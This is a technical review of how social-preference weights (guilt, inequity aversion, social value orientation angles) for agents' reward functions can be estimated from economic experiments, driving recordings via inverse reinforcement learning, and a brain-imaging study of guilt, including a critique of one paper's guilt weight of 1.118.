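The amount of their own payoff that people give up to reduce a partner's shortfall by one unit has the right units for a guilt weight. In experiments, this amount suggests a weight between 0.4 and 0.8 in Mehta and Shah's reward, instead of their 1.118. The estimate doesn't fit their penalty exactly, because the penalty measures the shortfall from a lottery's average payoff, which may not be what the partner expected.

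### Did the model's authors fit the answer?

In 2010 the economists Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked argued that the ultimatum experiments were consistent with many distributions of α and β, and that Fehr and Schmidt had chosen one that suited the other games they wanted to explain. Fehr and Schmidt rejected the criticism in a reply the same year.

Part of the complaint can be checked against later data from the London experiment. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that β stays below 0.83 and that people with a high α tend to have a high β, in order to account for results from other experiments. In London, seven of the 61 participants had a β above 0.83, and α and β were unrelated. But the distribution of α was close to the one they had assumed.

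The objection is a good reason not to give agents the 1999 distribution as if it had been measured. It applies less to the newer estimates, which come from experiments designed to measure the coefficients.

### One person, several games

The coefficients poorly predict what the same person will do in another game, which is a harder problem for a designer. Participants in the London experiment also played a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moved first, and a game in which two players could pay into a shared pot. Blanco and colleagues worked out which coefficients should lead to which choices.

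In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation paid each player £14, while exploiting a cooperator paid £17 and left the other player with £7. Exploitation is worth 17 − 10β to the second mover, which is less than 14 when β is above 0.3, so a second mover with a β above 0.3 should cooperate in return.

| Choice | Coefficient that favours it | Chose it, with that coefficient | Chose it, without |
|---|---|---|---|
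| Offering half in the ultimatum game | β above 0.5 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Paying into the shared pot | β above 0.3 | 31 of 41 | 13 of 20 |
| Returning cooperation | β above 0.3 | 19 of 41 | 4 of 20 |
| Cooperating as first mover | α below 0.52 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |

Only the third row shows a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance, and that result is borderline. For the other three choices, the model predicted the group's behavior better than individuals' behavior. For instance, 33 people had a β above 0.5 and 29 offered half, but these were often different people. An experiment with 61 participants can easily miss a modest relationship, so these results show that the coefficients are poor predictors but don't show that they are useless.

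Participants' choices were not random, since about a third were consistently cooperative or consistently uncooperative across all four. Whether someone returned cooperation also predicted their offers and contributions better than their β did. Blanco and colleagues conclude that people have several motives, including a wish to repay kindness, and that different games bring out different ones. They would trust a coefficient only in games where the same motives dominate, which they admit is hard to know in advance.

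The match at group level may be enough for a designer who wants a group of agents to resemble a group of people. But a designer who wants an agent to behave like one particular person should measure that person's behavior in a game as close as possible to the one the agent will play, because a single coefficient from a dictator game isn't enough.

### Outside the laboratory

Participants in these experiments deal with strangers for small sums, usually only once. *Do risk, time, and social preferences predict sustainable behavior?* (Nichols, Matt-Navarro and colleagues, 2026) combines studies that compare people's measured preferences with their environmental behaviour. Prosocial preferences predicted this behaviour, more strongly when researchers measured the preferences in the field or described the choices in terms of real effects. But Nichols and colleagues call the overall link with preferences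 measured in the laboratory "nuanced and modest".

Economists who defend the experiments point to broader patterns. Fehr and Charness (2025), in *Social Preferences*, review laboratory and field evidence and find that the two agree on several subjects, including how unequal wages affect morale and why employees resist pay cuts. They also conclude that purely selfish people are a minority. Fehr and Wu (2026), in *An agenda for real world fairness*, add that fairness concerns can change how markets and organisations behave even if only some people have them.

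This evidence supports including some social term in a model of human behaviour, but it doesn't establish the size of the coefficient. Workers may resent unfair pay in both settings without having a β of 0.331 in either. How much this matters depends on where the agents will operate. An agent that plays short games for points against strangers is in a similar position to the participants in these experiments. For an agent that will share a road or a warehouse with people every day, records of how people behave there are likely to be a better guide than their choices with £20 in a laboratory.

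## Inferring the coefficient from recorded behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates what people value by looking for the reward function that best explains their recorded behaviour. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. If researchers have already specified everything in the reward function except the social coefficient, they only need to estimate that one number. The method is most developed in research on driving, where road cameras have recorded many drivers giving up a little time to let a stranger merge.

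### One angle for each driver

The approach goes back to Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, who wanted self-driving cars to predict whether a human driver would give way. When two cars meet, they assume that the first driver maximises

$$g_1 = \cos\varphi_1\, r_1 + \sin\varphi_1\, r_2$$

Here $r_1$ is the driver's own reward, which can depend on delay, comfort, progress and the distance between cars, and $r_2$ is the other driver's. The angle φ is the driver's social value orientation. At 0° the driver counts only their own reward, at 45° both rewards equally, and at 90° only the other driver's.

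Dividing this by cos φ gives the familiar weight on the other's payoff, w = tan φ. Cooperation dominated in the prisoner's dilemma when w was above 2/3, which corresponds to an angle of 33.7°. Unlike the target angle in the SVO penalty, φ doesn't describe how the rewards should end up divided.

Drivers react to each other, so predicting one car's path means solving a game. Schwarting and colleagues' program looks for a Nash equilibrium at each of several candidate angles and gives the highest likelihood to the angle whose predicted path lies closest to the recorded one. They also describe a method based on maximum entropy.

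### The maximum-entropy estimate, step by step

People sometimes act against their own preferences, so an estimator has to allow for mistakes. Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that a driver is more likely to take a path the more it is worth to them:

$$P(\tau\mid\varphi) = \frac{\exp\bigl(\cos\varphi\, r_1(\tau) + \sin\varphi\, r_2(\tau)\bigr)}{Z(\varphi)}$$

Here τ is a path, and Z is the sum of the numerator over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities sum to 1. The name refers to the fact that this distribution has the highest entropy of all those with the same average rewards, so using it requires the fewest other assumptions.

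Suppose a driver can hold their speed, which is worth 3 to them and 0 to a merging driver, or yield, which is worth 2 to them and 3 to the merging driver. In ten recorded encounters, the driver yields seven times.

The calculation starts with a guess, say 15°. At that angle, holding speed is worth 3 cos 15° = 2.90 and yielding is worth 2 cos 15° + 3 sin 15° = 2.71. The exponentials of these values are 18.1 and 15.0, so the model gives yielding a probability of 15.0/33.1, or 45%.

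The next step compares average rewards. At 15°, the model expects the driver to earn 2.55 per encounter and the other driver to earn 1.36. The recorded averages are 2.3 and 2.1, so this driver gives up more, and the other driver gains more, than the guess implies. For each encounter, the log-likelihood changes with φ at a rate of

$$-\sin\varphi\,(2.3-2.55)+\cos\varphi\,(2.1-1.36)\approx 0.78$$

This is positive, so the program increases the angle a little and repeats the comparison until the expected averages match the recorded ones, which happens at 34°.

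| Angle φ | Weight on other's reward | Probability of yielding | Probability of 7 yields in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | 27% | 0.5% |
| 15° | 0.27 | 45% | 7.7% |
| 30° | 0.58 | 65% | 25.4% |
| 34° | 0.67 | 70% | 26.7% |
| 45° | 1 | 80% | 19.6% |
| 60° | 1.73 | 89% | 7.0% |

Ten encounters don't determine the angle precisely. A 95% interval based on the likelihood runs from about 11° to 67°.

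A real driver has far more than two options, and no program can add up every possible path to find Z. *A Cooperative Optimal Control Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Le and Malikopoulos, 2022) gives one way to avoid that sum when an automated car meets a human driver at a merge. It uses costs instead of rewards. Each driver has an individual cost for accelerating, braking or driving below the maximum speed, and both share a cost that rises as the cars get close to each other. Every tenth of a second, the algorithm takes the last two seconds of driving and computes what the human would have done at the current estimate of the angle. It then compares the individual and shared costs of that predicted driving with those of the recorded driving, and adjusts the angle once.

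With costs, the difference must be expected minus observed. The paper prints the reverse, which would move the estimate in the wrong direction. This may be only a misprint, since the automated car in its simulations responds sensibly to both selfish and altruistic drivers.

Le and Malikopoulos also replace the average over all paths with the single most likely path. That shortcut would fail in the two-choice example. Holding speed is more likely below 18.4° and yielding is more likely above it, so the estimate would settle around 18.4° whether the driver yielded seven or nine times in ten. The problem is less serious when a driver can brake a little more or less, because the most likely path then changes gradually with the angle.

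### What the recordings revealed

Schwarting and colleagues learned the reward functions from NGSIM, a public set of vehicle recordings including some from US Highway 101, and tested their method on 92 merges from NGSIM. The table shows the squared error of their predicted positions, relative to a model in which each driver treats the other cars as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Model of the drivers | Relative squared error |
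|---|---|
| Other cars as moving obstacles | 1.00 |
| Game between selfish drivers | 0.95 |
| Game, best constant angle for each encounter | 0.82 |
| Game, angle updated during the encounter | 0.75 |

The paper's main result is a 25% reduction in squared error, but 5 percentage points of that come from modelling the encounter as a game. The updated angle lowers the squared error by about 20% compared with selfish drivers in the same game. The total reduction is about 13% when error is measured as distance, because the square root of 0.75 is 0.87.

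Merging drivers had more competitive angles than the drivers they merged in front of, and the difference was statistically significant. But the angle also changed within a single encounter. In one merge, the driver in the target lane appeared selfish at first, more prosocial a few seconds later when dropping back, and selfish again after closing the gap. Psychologists use social value orientation to describe a person's general preferences, which are unlikely to change twice in a few seconds. The updated angle is closer to a description of what the driver is doing at that moment, which makes it useful for prediction but harder to use as a fixed coefficient for an agent.

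The recordings also include no independent measure of how much these drivers cared about others, so researchers can check the predicted paths but not the angle φ. Schwarting and colleagues did check the angle in a simulation, where they had given a car a true value of 80°. The angle can only be inferred from choices that affect others, so the estimate was poor while the cars were far apart, quickly approached 80° when they began to affect each other, and drifted away again after the merge.

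*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) uses Bayesian inference to estimate the angle. It starts with a range of plausible angles and updates the probability of each as it observes more of a car's movement. It then feeds the result into a diffusion model, a neural network that predicts a path by gradually removing noise from a random one. The data come from NGSIM and HighD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The model takes three seconds of driving as input and predicts the next five.

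The system's average position error was 0.28 m on NGSIM and 0.24 m on HighD, compared with 0.35 m and 0.31 m for the best of six earlier methods. To measure how much the estimated angle contributed, Zhou and colleagues also ran the system with the same fixed angle for every driver.

| Angle given to the model | NGSIM error | HighD error |
|---|---|---|
| 0° for everyone | 0.33 m | 0.30 m |
| 45° for everyone | 0.31 m | 0.28 m |
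| 90° for everyone | 0.36 m | 0.32 m |
| Estimated for each driver | 0.28 m | 0.24 m |

Estimating the angle therefore improves predictions by 3 or 4 centimetres, or 10% to 14%, over a fixed 45°. The gain is real, but its small size means that a wide range of angles fits the recordings nearly as well.

One example shows how hard the angles can be to interpret. A car travelling at about 7 m/s stayed slow while a faster one merged in front of it, and its estimated angle rose to about 135°. At that angle the weight on its own reward is negative, so the driver would be trying to lose time. The car was already slow before the merge began, so traffic ahead could explain its speed just as well as courtesy. Both cars sped up after the merge, but one car's angle rose towards 135° while the other's fell to about 22°.

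All three driving papers use the inferred angle to predict other people's behaviour, but none requires the automated car to adopt it. Le and Malikopoulos set the car's own angle to 90° minus the human's, so that the car is more generous to selfish drivers. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that the user could choose the car's angle or that it could change with the situation. The designer therefore still chooses the agent's own coefficient, even when the one used to describe people comes from data.

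### Recovering a whole reward function

*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) estimates each agent's entire reward function instead of fitting one angle. The method learns the value of each agent's actions, averaged over what the other agents are likely to do. It assumes that the agent chooses more valuable actions more often, as in the driving example, and infers the rewards from those values.

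Haynam and colleagues tested the method on a gem-collecting game, on Overcooked, and on a simulated crossroads where four cars each earn 2 for arriving and lose 4 for a collision. They report that it often beats earlier multi-agent methods by a factor of two to five or more in average reward, data efficiency, and accuracy in recovering the rewards. The demonstrations came from trained agents, not people, so the true rewards are known and the recovered ones can be checked against them. Traffic recordings don't allow this check.

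However, the result contains no social coefficient, and extracting one can be difficult. In the gem game, each agent earns 1 for a gem of its own colour. Purple gems are worth six times as much, but both agents must stand on one at once to collect it. Suppose that both agents earn 6 from a purple gem and that one of them also values its partner's reward with weight w. The gem is then worth 6 + 6w to that agent. A recovered value of 9 would imply a w of 0.5, but only if the researcher already knew that the agent's own share was 6. Otherwise, the researcher could not distinguish this agent from one that simply likes purple gems.

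### Tuning against human data

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead used human data to test coefficients. They built a computer game in which one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car, and both try to cross the same spot first. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some by changing speed. The first to cross gets 50 more. A collision resets both scores to zero, then deducts 100 points from the driver and 150 from the pedestrian. The researchers recorded 3,456 games between 96 people.

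They derived three principles from these games. In successful games, the outcome became predictable early, one player claimed priority while the other yielded, and the player with the better starting position or speed tended to go first. They expressed the second principle in terms of SVO angles, which should add up to 90° for the two players, so a player at 20° is well matched with one at 70°.

Yang and colleagues then trained two reinforcement learning agents. One was rewarded only for the task. The other was also penalised for unpredictable outcomes and for angles that didn't add up to 90°, and rewarded for the two players' combined welfare. They chose all the coefficients by testing combinations of values from a fixed list (a grid search) on 5% of the human data, or about 173 games. The selected values were 0.010 for predictability, 0.020 for the angles and 0.010 for welfare.

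With the social terms, the estimated probability of a collision in training fell to about 0.05, compared with 0.15 for the other agent. The angles also added up to about 90° instead of 75°, although the penalty rewards this. In a tournament of ten programs, the agent with social terms had the highest individual score and the highest combined score for both players. It had trained against the same kinds of opponents it met in the tournament, which were programs distilled from human play or from language models. The grid search had also doubled the weight on avoiding collisions, from 0.015 to 0.030, so the social terms may not account for all of the improvement.

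People never played against these agents. In a separate experiment, 24 new participants played against small networks trained to copy a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under four different prompts. With the prompt that described the three principles, the combined score of the person and the network was nearly four times as high as with a plain prompt, and 43% higher than the average for pairs of people in the first experiment. The participants' own scores were also highest with this prompt, averaging 68 points. People therefore coordinated better with agents that followed the principles, but those agents had no reward coefficients, so the experiment did not test whether 0.020 is a good value.

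Much of the improvement may come from caution. On the combined score, a prompt that simply ranked avoiding collisions above crossing first was within 12% of the social-norms prompt and about 28% better than pairs of people.

The grid search is a mixed case because it used human data but didn't estimate a human quantity. An estimate of φ is the angle that makes people's recorded choices most probable, whereas Yang and colleagues' 0.020 is the penalty that did best in a search for a good agent. Human data can improve such a search by making it less likely to favour agents that only work with copies of themselves. To turn the search into an estimate, the researchers would have to score each value by how well it predicts what people did, then test the best-scoring value on games left out of the search.

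### Why the same behaviour can give different coefficients

Behaviour never determines a reward completely. Ng and colleagues proved that scaling all rewards or adding a potential-based term leaves optimal behaviour unchanged, so watching an optimal agent cannot reveal either change. The social coefficient is similarly hard to identify. A perfectly rational player who cooperates a thousand times in the earlier prisoner's dilemma could have any angle from 33.7° to 90°. Researchers can narrow this range by observing the same person in situations with different thresholds, as Blanco and colleagues did with their modified dictator game. Researchers can arrange such situations in a laboratory, but on a motorway they depend on the traffic to produce them.

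Maximum-entropy IRL gives a single answer because it also uses people's mistakes, but this makes the answer depend on how many mistakes it expects. The formula can include a rationality setting κ that multiplies the driver's whole objective. A high κ describes someone who nearly always picks the better option, and the earlier calculation used κ = 1. The same seven yields in ten give these estimates:

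| Assumed rationality κ | Estimated angle | Weight on other's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51° | 1.23 |
| 1 | 34° | 0.67 |
| 2 | 26° | 0.49 |

Only the first of these is clearly above the threshold for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and the last is well below it. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as doubling κ, so the estimate also depends on the units of reward, even though tan φ has no units.

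If the driver yields in all ten encounters and κ is fixed at 1, the best-fitting angle is 108°, which again implies that the driver wants to lose time. The driver is just more consistent than the model predicts, and only the angle can be adjusted to fit that consistency. Some of the angles above 90° in other estimates might have the same cause.

*SocialDriveGen* (Tian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related objection, that a single angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver, who cares about their own safety, from a reckless one, who cares about nobody's. In the example, a driver indifferent to both rewards would yield half the time and receive an angle of 18°. The paper therefore adds a second coefficient for how much a driver cares about safety and comfort overall. It sets both coefficients by hand, because its aim is to generate varied simulated traffic, but researchers could estimate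 both with enough data on each driver.

Caution is a more practical problem, because careful and considerate drivers both slow down. Suppose the risk of collision makes holding speed worth 1.85 points less to the driver, and the researcher leaves this out of $r_1$. Holding speed is then worth 1.15 to the driver, and yielding is worth 2. A completely selfish driver would yield seven times in ten, and the researcher would report an angle of 34°.

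Several of these studies use definitions that mix concern for others with self-protection. Le and Malikopoulos's shared cost is a penalty for coming close to a collision, which a selfish driver also wants to avoid. Zhou and colleagues count safe distances as part of the social reward. Yang and colleagues compute the angle directly from speeds. In their formula, a car that has matched the pedestrian's scaled average speed has an angle of 45° if it is moving at the average human speed, and about 70° if it is 1 m/s slower, whatever the reason. Researchers could separate the two motives by finding situations where yielding helps the other driver without making the yielding driver safer, such as when a driver in a slow queue leaves a gap for a car waiting in a side road.

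Finally, an angle only has meaning together with the rewards it combines. Le and Malikopoulos multiply their shared cost by 10 million before applying the angle, to make it comparable in scale with the other costs. With a factor of 5 million, a driver at 45° would need an angle of 63° to behave the same way. The angle also depends on the instrument used to measure it. A person who puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's payoff has an angle of 27° under the driving formula but about 37° on the slider measure. Tian and colleagues add that drivers can't see where others are going, so they can realistically care only about others' safety and comfort. An angle fitted with the other driver's full reward therefore measures something different from one fitted with only that driver's safety and comfort.

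A designer who used the 34° estimated from motorway driving in Cleanup would have to assume that an apple matters to an agent the way a few seconds matter to a driver. It would be safer to record people playing Cleanup and fit the angle to their play, with apples as the reward. Before trusting the result, the designer could train agents with known angles in the same game and check that the estimator recovers those angles, as Schwarting and colleagues did with their simulated car at 80°.

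## Taking a guilt penalty from a brain-imaging experiment

People's feelings, like their choices, are evidence of how much they care about others. Mehta and Shah based their guilt weight of 1.118 on the happiness ratings of people who gambled on behalf of a partner while in a brain scanner. Agents trained with this weight chose the safe option in 45.9% of rounds, compared with 48.4% for people. Mehta and Shah conclude that human data can constrain a social term more tightly than a designer's usual defaults. But the match between agents and people depends on the agents having faced different lotteries.

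### The experiment

In *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026) ran the task with 40 people outside a scanner, then with 44 others inside one. Mehta and Shah used the public records of the scanner study, which cover 40 people.

Each participant first met a partner of the same sex and played a short game in which they took turns drawing half of a picture blindfolded while the other gave instructions. The game was meant to create a friendly bond, since people feel more guilt towards someone they like. In the scanner study, the partner was one of the experimenters.

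The participant then faced a series of choices between a safe amount of money and a lottery with two equally likely outcomes. In the Solo condition, participants chose only for themselves. In the Social condition, they chose for themselves and the partner. In the Partner condition, they believed that the partner was choosing for both, but an algorithm made the choices, always picking the option with the higher average payoff. When a lottery affected both players, the computer drew a separate outcome for each, so one could win while the other lost.

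A third of the trials offered a choice between a certain gain of 10 to 30 cents and a lottery that paid either nothing or 1.68 to 5 times that amount. Another third offered the same kind of choice with losses instead of gains. The rest were mixed trials, in which the safe option was worth nothing and the lottery led to either a gain of 15 to 75 cents or a loss 0.2 to 2 times as large.

After every two trials, participants answered the question "How happy are you right now?" by moving a cursor along a 100-position scale. When the partner got the worse outcome of a lottery, participants were less happy if they had chosen the lottery than if the partner had. Gädeke and colleagues call this difference the guilt effect. It appeared in both groups, whether the participant's own outcome was good or bad. Responsibility made no clear difference after good outcomes for the partner, so a general dislike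 of making decisions is unlikely to explain the guilt effect.

Gädeke and colleagues expressed each rating in standard deviations of that person's ratings, to compare people who use the scale differently. In the scanner study, the partner's outcome affected happiness by 0.33 standard deviations more when the participant had chosen the lottery (95% interval 0.10 to 0.56), compared with 0.37 in the first group. The effect is therefore reasonably well established, but nobody asked the participants whether they felt guilty, and Gädeke and colleagues accept that some may have felt empathy or a sense of failure instead.

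### Modelling happiness from moment to moment

Researchers who study momentary happiness usually explain it by recent events:

$$\text{Happiness}(t)=b_1\sum_{j=1}^{t}f^{\,t-j}\,\mathrm{CR}_j+b_2\sum_{j=1}^{t}f^{\,t-j}\,\mathrm{EV}_j+b_3\sum_{j=1}^{t}f^{\,t-j}\,\mathrm{RPE}_j$$

CR is the certain reward from a safe choice, and EV is the average payoff of a lottery the person chose. RPE, the reward prediction error, is the lottery's outcome minus EV, so winning 60 cents in a lottery between 0 and 60 gives an RPE of 30. The forgetting factor f lies between 0 and 1 and makes older events count for less. Its typical value in the scanner study was about 0.44, so an event two trials ago had about a fifth of the influence of the latest one.

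This model fits well for something as changeable as mood. In *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, a version that allows for gradual drift explained on average 47% to 69% of the variation in each person's happiness, depending on the dataset. Rutledge, de Berker and colleagues (2016), in *The social contingency of momentary subjective well-being*, found that a partner's rewards also affect a person's happiness, and that unequal outcomes lower average happiness whichever person gets more.

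Gädeke and colleagues compared five versions of the model. The best-fitting version added the partner's prediction errors, with one weight for lotteries the participant had chosen and another for lotteries the partner had chosen. It explained 43% of the variation in the scanner study, compared with 37% for the basic model. The partner's prediction errors clearly affected participants who were responsible for them, though less than participants' own prediction errors did. The difference between the two weights, which is closest to a measure of guilt, was not statistically clear in the scanner study (p = 0.16) but was clearer in the first group (p = 0.033).

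### From ratings to 1.118

Mehta and Shah fitted a simpler model. They divided each person's record into the stretches between one happiness rating and the next, counted the outcomes of each type in each stretch, and estimated

$$\Delta h_{ik}=a+\sum_j \beta_j\,n_{jk}+g_i+\varepsilon_{ik}$$

Here $\Delta h_{ik}$ is the change in participant i's happiness over stretch k, $n_{jk}$ is the number of outcomes of type j, and $g_i$ is a constant for each person. Outcomes are classified by whether they were good or bad, whose they were, and which condition they occurred in, with separate types for safe outcomes. Mehta and Shah report nine types, but their description yields ten even before the safe outcomes are counted, so a reader cannot rebuild the regression exactly.

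The guilt weight is the difference between two of the coefficients:

$$w=\beta_{\text{partner's bad outcome, partner chose}}-\beta_{\text{partner's bad outcome, participant chose}}$$

If a partner's bad outcome lowered happiness by 3 points when the partner had chosen and by 4.118 points when the participant had, w would be −3 − (−4.118) = 1.118. The subtraction removes the sympathy people would feel anyway and leaves the drop in happiness due to responsibility.

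The regression counts bad outcomes without recording their size, so a partner's loss of 10 cents has the same effect as a loss of 60. The coefficient is in happiness points per bad outcome, so applying it to payoffs in the reward function causes the units problem described earlier.

### What the weight does to an agent

The agents played a simplified version of the Social and Partner conditions for 20 rounds. A choice didn't affect later lotteries, and the other agent could not respond to it, so each round was a separate decision.

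As in the earlier calculation, gambling costs the decider an average penalty of wh/2, where h, the half-spread, is how far each outcome lies from the lottery's average, EV. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about its average reward, therefore gambles only if

$$\mathrm{EV}-v_{\text{safe}}>\frac{wh}{2}$$

Mehta and Shah drew h from a normal distribution with a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5. At h = 15 and w = 1.118, the agent takes the lottery only if it is worth at least 8.4 more than the safe option. The penalty includes the partner's bad luck but not their good luck, so the agent will turn down a lottery worth 8 more. The partner receives the same average payoff as the decider, so this refusal lowers the partner's payoff by 8 on average.

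Mehta and Shah trained a pair of agents for 20,000 episodes at each of four values of the weight w: 0 (the selfish pair), 0.5, 1 and 1.118. They chose the learning settings using the selfish pair and kept them for the others, so that differences in behaviour would come from w. They then tested each pair on 1,000 new episodes.

| Weight w | Extra average payoff needed at h = 15 | Share of safe choices | KL divergence from people | Penalty per episode |
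|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.4717 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 0.150 | 0.3097 | 2.146 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 0.398 | 0.0153 | 3.105 |
| 1.118 | 8.4 | 0.459 | 0.0012 | 2.863 |
| People, Social condition | | 0.484 | | |

The selfish agents had the highest total reward, 22.7 compared with 18.4 at w = 1.118. Mehta and Shah point out that a designer who looked only at total reward would have preferred the selfish agents. Comparing the agents with people gives a different ranking, so it makes sense to include a human benchmark when the aim is human-like behaviour.

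The fourth column uses Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution predicts data that come from another. If people choose the safe option with probability p and agents do so with probability q,

$$\mathrm{KL}=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

It is 0 when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. For p = 0.484 and q = 0.459, the two parts are 0.0257 and −0.0244, which add up to 0.0013. This differs from the reported 0.0012 only because the published rates are rounded.

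These divergences can be converted into the average number of choices an observer would need to see before the odds were 20 to 1 that the choices came from people and not from the agents. The number is ln 20 divided by the divergence, which gives about 2,500 choices for the agents with w = 1.118, about 200 for those with w = 1, and six or seven for the selfish ones.

For small gaps, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the gap. Mehta and Shah report that the divergence is 12.8 times smaller at w = 1.118 than at w = 1, but the gap shrinks only from 8.6 to 2.5 percentage points. The divergence also depends only on how often agents choose the safe option, not on when they do. An agent that ignored the payoffs and tossed a coin would have a divergence of 0.0005, less than half that of the guilt-trained agents.

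Mehta and Shah also find it notable that agents with w = 1.118 received a smaller total penalty than agents with w = 1. The threshold calculation explains this without human data. Payoffs are divided by 30, so the expected penalty over 20 rounds is about 5w times the share of risky choices. This gives 2.1, 3.0 and 3.0 for the three positive weights, close to the reported totals. A larger weight increases the penalty for each bad outcome but also makes agents gamble less, and between 1 and 1.118 the two effects nearly cancel.

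### How much the human data determined

The estimate of 1.118 has a standard error of 7.39, so its 95% interval runs from about −13 to 16. At the lower end, an agent would gain from its partner's bad luck. At the upper end, it would need an extra 117 points on average to accept a typical lottery. All four weights in the experiment lie well inside this interval.

Mehta and Shah report that the estimate is not statistically significant (p = 0.44) and say they treat it as a prior on the size of the penalty, meaning a starting belief that later evidence can revise. As a normal distribution, this prior would place only about 5% of its probability between 0.5 and 1.5, and 44% below zero, so it would give little reason to choose 1.118 over other values. They also report an effect size of 0.214. If that is the average contrast across 40 people divided by its standard deviation, the p-value should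 be about 0.09, so the two figures presumably come from different calculations.

The agents' share of safe choices rose with each increase in w. It rose by 0.061 between w = 1 and w = 1.118, and at that rate would reach 0.484 at a weight of about 1.17. Sweeping w to match the human rate would therefore have worked at least as well as the regression, without any happiness ratings. Mehta and Shah argue that the match depends on the human-derived scale, not just the size of the coefficient. Their experiment can't distinguish these explanations because 1.118 was the largest weight they tested.

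Each weight also had only one training run, with a single random seed. The 1,000 test episodes show how that pair of agents behaves, but not how much another pair trained at the same weight would differ. A difference of 6 percentage points between two runs could partly be due to chance. Training took about an hour per weight on one processor, so ten runs at each of eight weights would have taken about 80 hours.

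### The lotteries people faced

In the human task, every lottery came with a particular safe option. Mehta and Shah picked the safe amount and the lottery's average payoff in two separate draws from the values in the human data, then drew the spread from their own distribution. The agents could therefore face combinations that no participant saw, which matters more than the choice between w = 1 and w = 1.118.

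Gädeke and colleagues list all the amounts, so the threshold can be applied to the original lotteries. In a gain trial, the safe option pays s and the lottery pays either 0 or ms. Its average is ms/2, and so is its half-spread. Gambling is worthwhile if

$$\frac{ms}{2}-s>\frac{w\,ms}{4},\qquad\text{or}\qquad m>\frac{4}{2-w}$$

In gain trials, a selfish agent gambles when m is above 2. An agent with w = 1.118 gambles only when m is above 4.5, and only one of the experiment's ten multipliers, 5, is that large. In mixed trials, an agent gambles only when the loss is smaller than (2 − w)/(2 + w) times the gain. In loss trials, it gambles only when m is below 4/(2 + w), and no multiplier is that small once w exceeds 0.38. The stake s cancels out of all three conditions, so they don't depend on the units of payoff.

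The table shows how often a risk-neutral agent would choose the safe option if each multiplier came up equally often and the agent broke ties at random. The last column repeats the rates from the agents' own game.

| Weight w | Gain trials | Mixed trials | Loss trials | All trials | Trained agents, in their own game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 35% | 75% | 45% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 100% | 73% | 15% |
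| 1 | 80% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| 1.118 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 93% | 46% |

On the lotteries people faced, the selfish agent comes closest to the human rate of 48.4%, with a KL divergence of about 0.002. The agent with the guilt weight of 1.118 is furthest away, with a divergence of 0.74. This reverses the ranking in the original results.

The selfish agents in the trained experiment chose the safe option in only 10% of rounds. Either their lotteries were much more attractive than the ones in the human task, or they hadn't learned to turn down bad ones. An agent in such a game needs a large guilt penalty to choose the safe option 48% of the time, while in the human task it needs none.

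This calculation shows that the human rate is no evidence for a weight near 1.118. It doesn't show that people feel no guilt. Real choices are noisy, and noise pulls any rate towards 50%, so a person with some guilt could also end up near 48%.

### Choosing alone and choosing for two

The Solo condition provides a more direct test, because a guilt penalty has no effect when there is no partner to harm. If guilt made people cautious, they should gamble more when choosing only for themselves, but in the scanner study they did not. Using linear regression, Gädeke and colleagues estimate the difference between the two conditions at about 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 2. An agent with w = 1.118 that chose only for itself would behave like the selfish agents, so its share of safe choices should fall from 46% to about 10%.

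Risk aversion could also contribute to the human rate. Like a guilt-penalised agent, a risk-averse person needs a lottery to be worth more on average than the safe option, but this holds even when the person is choosing alone. Gädeke and colleagues estimated how much extra average payoff people needed before gambling and found no difference between the Solo and Social conditions in either group. A reward function with a penalty for risk and no social term might therefore describe these participants better than one with guilt.

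The same regressions allow a rough estimate of the guilt weight from choices. People in the first group gambled slightly less when a partner was involved. Dividing the effect of the condition (0.164) by the effect of one extra cent of average payoff (0.074) shows that they required an extra 2.2 cents. The average half-spread in the task was about 32 cents, so setting 32w/2 equal to 2.2 gives a w of 0.14. The same calculation for the scanner study gives 0.01, and the upper end of the 95% interval gives only 0.09. These figures treat every lottery as having the average spread, but even a large error would leave them well below 1.118.

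Other research gives little reason to expect a strong effect. Gädeke and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that compare risky choices made for oneself with those made for others. One found no overall difference, and the other found that people take slightly more risk when choosing for others, the opposite of what a guilt penalty predicts. They also note that their design may have weakened any difference, because participants always had money at stake themselves.

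### Turning feelings into payoffs

Comparing guilt with how participants felt about their own results still gives a weight from the ratings and avoids the units problem. Gädeke and colleagues estimate that winning a lottery instead of losing it raised happiness by about 1.02 standard deviations in the scanner study. In the same regression, responsibility increased the effect of the partner's outcome by 0.29, which is 28% of the effect of winning. In the reward function, the difference between the decider winning and losing is 2h, and the guilt penalty is wh when the partner loses. The ratio of the penalty to that difference is w/2, and setting it equal to 0.29/1.02 gives a w of about 0.57. The first group's results give 0.84.

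These weights, 0.57 and 0.84, don't change if the happiness scale runs to 10 instead of 100. They are also close to the range of 0.4 to 0.8 from Bellemare and colleagues' experiment. But in the agents' game, agents with weights between 0.5 and 1 chose the safe option in 15% to 40% of rounds, so correcting the units would have made the agents match people less closely.

The larger problem is that the guilt weight is about 0.6 or 0.8 when estimated from feelings, but about 0.01 or 0.14 when estimated from choices in the same experiments. People felt worse after harming a partner, yet hardly changed what they chose. They may not have anticipated the feeling, or they may have thought a good lottery was worth taking for the partner's sake too. A reward function has to predict choices, so the choice-based weights are the better guide here.

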